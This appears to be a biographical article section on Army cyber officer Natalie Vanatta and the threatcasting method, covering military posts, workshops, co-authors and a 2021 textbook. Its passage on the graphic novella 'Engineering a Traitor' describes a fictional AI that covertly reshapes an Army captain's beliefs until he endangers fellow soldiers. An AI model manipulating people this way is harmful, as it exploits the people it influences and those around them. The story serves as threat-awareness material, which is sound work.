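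The 2016 list of warning signs was only moderately novel. One sign was a hack that makes people doubt an election. The theft of Democratic Party emails had been major news since July, a month before the workshop, and the report's editors later attached a December 2016 news story about alleged Russian hacking. Another sign was the use of robots to kill in domestic policing, which Dallas police had also done that July. Vanatta's group listed "November 8th, 2016", the date of the presidential election, without saying which result it was worried about.

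The closest thing to evidence of a better decision in the textbook's opening is General Hernandez's story about news that matched the workshop's discussion. Hernandez, the first head of Army Cyber Command, was well placed to judge whether a warning was useful. He said, "It wasn't a surprise," and feeling ready excited him more than the match did.

But Johnson tells this story himself, in his textbook with Vanatta, and he had a method to promote. Hernandez was not neutral either, since the workshop's participant list gives his affiliation as the Army Cyber Institute. Johnson says only that the news was international and involved a new technology. He never names the event, describes the plan or says whether anyone used it. Without the event's name, readers can't check how closely it matched any of the fourteen futures in the 2016 report.

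## Cyber team leader, academy professor and co-author, 2018 to 2026

By late 2018 Vanatta was team leader of the 01 National Cyber Protection Team, a military team that defended real networks. The post is listed in the author note of the journal paper on threatcasting. The note probably dates from that autumn, because Vanatta and Johnson cite a web page they read on 3 October 2018. Vanatta still had the job in June 2019 and had left it by October 2021.

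### Leading a cyber protection team

A cyber protection team has about 39 people and specialises in defence. US Cyber Command, which runs the country's military cyber operations, planned 68 of these teams among its original 133. Most defend the armed forces' own systems. The national teams belong to the Cyber National Mission Force, the part of the command that deals with foreign hackers who threaten the country.

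A team usually begins by mapping a network and identifying the most important machines, such as the controllers in a power plant. They learn what normal traffic looks like, search for signs of an intruder, and help the owner remove any intruder and close the way in. The leader assigns specialists to these jobs and answers to commanders for their training and results. The leader also has to win the trust of the network's owner, who may not want soldiers looking through the company's systems. The public record does not include which networks Vanatta's team worked on or what it found.

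The author note describes the team as "defending forward in the nation's critical infrastructure", which could mean working inside American companies, operating abroad to protect them, or both. In its 2018 cyber strategy, the Defense Department used "defend forward" to mean stopping attacks at their source, usually on foreign networks. A military team can also work on an American company's network, but it generally needs a request through a civilian agency first. Either way, the job put Vanatta close to the question, left open in their 2017 article, of who should step in when private owners can't defend themselves.

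Vanatta had also been technical director of Joint Task Force Ares, which Cyber Command set up in 2016 to attack the Islamic State's propaganda and communications online. A technical director advises the commander on what an operation can achieve and what might go wrong. The 2018 note lists the post, so Vanatta must have held it between 2016 and 2018, around the time of the first two workshops. This is the only job in Vanatta's public record with a clearly offensive purpose. It probably helped with threatcasting, where groups have to think like attackers, but neither Vanatta nor Johnson has written about any connection.

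### Academy professor and lieutenant colonel

Vanatta was an assistant professor in July 2017 and had become an academy professor by the time of the 2018 note. Most officers who teach at West Point arrive as captains or majors with a master's degree, stay for two or three years and return to the field. Academy professors are senior officers, normally with doctorates, who stay much longer, often until they retire. They oversee courses and research and train the junior officers who teach there temporarily. They can also return to operational units for a time, which would explain how Vanatta kept the title while leading a cyber protection team.

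Vanatta was a captain in Kuwait, a major when they finished the doctorate in June 2013, and a lieutenant colonel by October 2021. No public source gives the date of the promotion to lieutenant colonel, but it may well have come by 2018, because Vanatta joined before September 2001 and Army officers usually reach that rank after about 16 or 17 years.

### The GovCast interview

Vanatta discussed threatcasting in a 22-minute interview on GovCast, a podcast about government technology. Play Podcasts' *GovCIO Media & Research Podcasts* dates the episode to 26 June 2019. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *Natalie Vanatta, Academy Professor, Army Cyber Institute*, she explained the methods behind threatcasting and how technologies such as AI could help people manage cyber risk.

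This was a change of emphasis from the Tempe report, which had mostly treated AI as a danger. The published summary doesn't name a particular use of AI. One candidate is the software that Vanatta and Johnson had proposed for finding flags. Another, closer to Vanatta's job at the time, is a program that learns what normal traffic looks like, which can help a protection team find a few traces of an intruder in a huge amount of it.

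### *Engineering a Traitor*

Vanatta and Johnson also tried to bring their results to people who would never read a technical report. The Tempe workshop had produced more than ten stories about AI surveillance and coercion, but most had only indirect links to the military, and they thought senior officers would not find them compelling. They used the threats from those stories in a new one for soldiers, the graphic novella *Engineering a Traitor*.

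Its main character is an Army captain, Jake Roberts. An AI singles out Roberts, gradually alters the captain's beliefs and nudges the captain's behaviour until Roberts unknowingly becomes a danger to other soldiers. The Army trains its people to spot signs that a colleague is becoming a threat. Vanatta and Johnson point out that recruitment and radicalisation could look different when carried out by technology, so those signs may not appear.

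The Army had used comics for decades, most famously in *PS Magazine*, where the artist Will Eisner taught soldiers to maintain their equipment. Those comics covered tasks that have a right answer, such as cleaning a rifle. *Engineering a Traitor* leaves readers to work out how anyone could have protected Roberts, so it is better suited to starting a discussion than to training. Vanatta and Johnson intended this, and describe readers as doing their own backcasting.

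Vanatta and Johnson end their paper with a much bigger claim. They write that threatcasting is no crystal ball, but that with only the information available in 1935 it "could have gotten us closer to a Hiroshima prediction than most". Nobody can test this, but the idea has some merit, since H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a novel in 1914, 24 years before chemists discovered nuclear fission. Still, hardly any of Wells's first readers could have known which of his inventions to take seriously, and a general with 22 futures from a workshop would have much the same difficulty.

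### Workshops without Vanatta

Other people had begun to use threatcasting. Kate O'Keeffe, who ran an innovation programme at the technology company Cisco, used it in 2017 to explore threats to the digital supply chain. She said she used it because people "aren't wired to imagine the future" and need a world in which they can immerse themselves.

The Army Cyber Institute was also preparing workshops under other officers. Beum (2021), in *Building relationships to combat future cyber threats*, described a virtual session planned for that April with 23 participants from 13 organisations. The organisers told participants to assume that China had won, replacing Western institutions, laws and values with its own, and asked how it might have used information to do so. Beum doesn't mention Vanatta, but quotes Major Jessica Dawson of the institute, who credits Captain Maxim Kovalsky of the 75th Innovation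 Command, an Army Reserve unit, with developing the session.

This is encouraging for Vanatta, because a procedure that only its inventors could run would be of little use to the Army. It also makes Vanatta's influence harder to trace. Their work on the February 2020 workshop on weapons of mass destruction and on a book chapter with Johnson that year is documented, but it would be a mistake to credit Vanatta with everything the institute or the Threatcasting Lab produced.

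### Cyndi Coon and the lab's three openings

Cyndi Coon, Vanatta and Johnson's co-author on the textbook, trained as an artist, with a bachelor's degree from Kendall College of Art and Design in Michigan and a master's from Arizona State University. Coon has taught at Arizona State and at community colleges in Arizona. Coon also founded and runs Laboratory5, a company that develops scenarios to help government agencies, the military, universities and non-profit organisations decide what to do.

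Part of the Threatcasting Lab's stated mission is to get soldiers, academics, companies and officials to exchange information. Coon's skills suit that work. According to the biographies in Johnson, Vanatta and Coon's textbook, Coon is the lab's chief of staff and a trained facilitator who turns research into stories and training materials.

That title helps to identify two people who are unnamed in the textbook's passage about poetry. The lab usually opens its big meetings with a poem. People who have come to discuss threats don't expect one, and the slight discomfort is meant to pull them out of their daily routine. Johnson usually chooses T. S. Eliot's "Burnt Norton". The "chief of staff" reads some lines by Roald Dahl about secrets hidden in unlikely places, and the "senior advisor" prefers the chorus of "Tubthumping", a 1997 pop song by Chumbawamba about getting up after being knocked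 down.

The chief of staff is Coon. The senior advisor is almost certainly Vanatta, who had that title in the 2017 Tempe report. The three openings would then match the book's three authors. The advisor also says they last analysed poetry for a college humanities requirement, which would fit a mathematician with degrees in computer and systems engineering.

If the advisor is Vanatta, this is one of the few places where they write about what the work feels like. The advisor cheerfully admits that a magazine poll ranked the song among the ten worst of the 1990s, then explains that participants can become overwhelmed by the grim futures they invent. They feel especially bad for the character who has to live there. Reading all the worksheets afterwards can also get analysts down, so the advisor plays loud music while working. The distress comes partly from the method itself, which uses a story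 about one person's life to make a threat feel real.

### The textbook

Vanatta wrote *Threatcasting* with Johnson and Coon, and Morgan & Claypool published it on 7 October 2021. The 311-page book is for anyone from a student to a professional who has to run a workshop. The first part teaches the six phases through case studies, interviews and exercises. The second is a very practical handbook, with separate chapters for a large group, a small group and a person working alone. The large-group chapter has about 15 pages on logistics.

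The solo version is an odd fit for a method built around mixed groups. Vanatta, Johnson and Coon advise organisers to include outliers, trained futurists and young people. Someone working alone can read what experts think but has nobody to argue with. The chapter on working alone is only about 12 pages long and is probably best treated as a way to practise.

The three authors call the phases "rigid" and say nobody may skip one. Within them, though, the lead analyst has a lot of freedom. The same person may define the question, choose the experts and participants, run the workshop, interpret the results and write the report. The book offers two safeguards. Analysts should document every step so that others can see the data, and participants or outside experts can review the findings. But the review is optional, and the people most likely to do it are those the analyst chose.

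A 20-page practice project between the two parts has readers carry out a complete mock threatcasting on "the next biological public health crisis". The subject was obvious but awkward in 2021. Early news of COVID-19 had apparently skewed the February 2020 workshop, and the textbook's readers had since lived through more than a year of the pandemic, so many would surely have imagined another COVID. The project is therefore a good exercise in noticing how far the present shapes a picture of the future, provided that a teacher points it out.

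### Reception

The main published response to the book is its own foreword, dated 4 July 2021, by Andy Hines, who teaches foresight at the University of Houston. Hines's best argument is that a detailed manual gives others something to use and improve, whereas futurists often keep their methods secret for commercial reasons or are too busy with the next client to write them down. Hines also liked the exercises and the friendly tone, and thought the method matched the skills that a professional association of futurists had set out in 2017.

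Matching accepted practice is a reasonable test of whether a method is respectable, but it doesn't show that organisations make better decisions after using the method. People who write forewords also rarely criticise the book, and Hines had already worked with Johnson on including science fiction prototyping in a survey of the field. The foreword is mostly about Johnson, and Hines names Vanatta only in the last sentence.

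Hines and Brown differ somewhat on how new threatcasting is. Hines thought it closely resembled the framework that Houston already taught, with some "special sauce" from Johnson. Brown cited a 2008 review of more than 25 foresight methods and argued that none explicitly started from a future that people want to avoid, as threatcasting does. Hines seems closer to right, because Herman Kahn, whom Brown names as a founder of scenario planning, was writing about the course and aftermath of nuclear war by 1960. Johnson and Vanatta added a particular combination of steps more than the idea of studying bad futures.

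The textbook appears to have no independent reviews. Brown finished the dissertation five months before the book came out and was also a colleague of all three authors.

### The last public record

The textbook was the first volume in Synthesis Lectures on Threatcasting, a series that Johnson and Vanatta edit. The series grew slowly. Two more titles carry a 2026 copyright: *Storycasting* by Christopher Owens and *Futurecasting*, which Johnson and Coon (2026) wrote without Vanatta. The publisher promises "predictive models" in its description of *Futurecasting*, which is surprising because the threatcasting textbook firmly rejects prediction.

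The publisher still lists Vanatta as a series editor, but such a listing can easily go unchanged for years. The last reliable record of Vanatta's rank and post is the biography in their latest known publication, the October 2021 book by Johnson, Vanatta and Coon. Vanatta was then a lieutenant colonel, an academy professor, the leader of the Army Cyber Institute's research team on emerging technologies, and an adjunct associate professor at Columbia University. Public sources don't show whether Vanatta has since been promoted again, changed jobs or left the Army.
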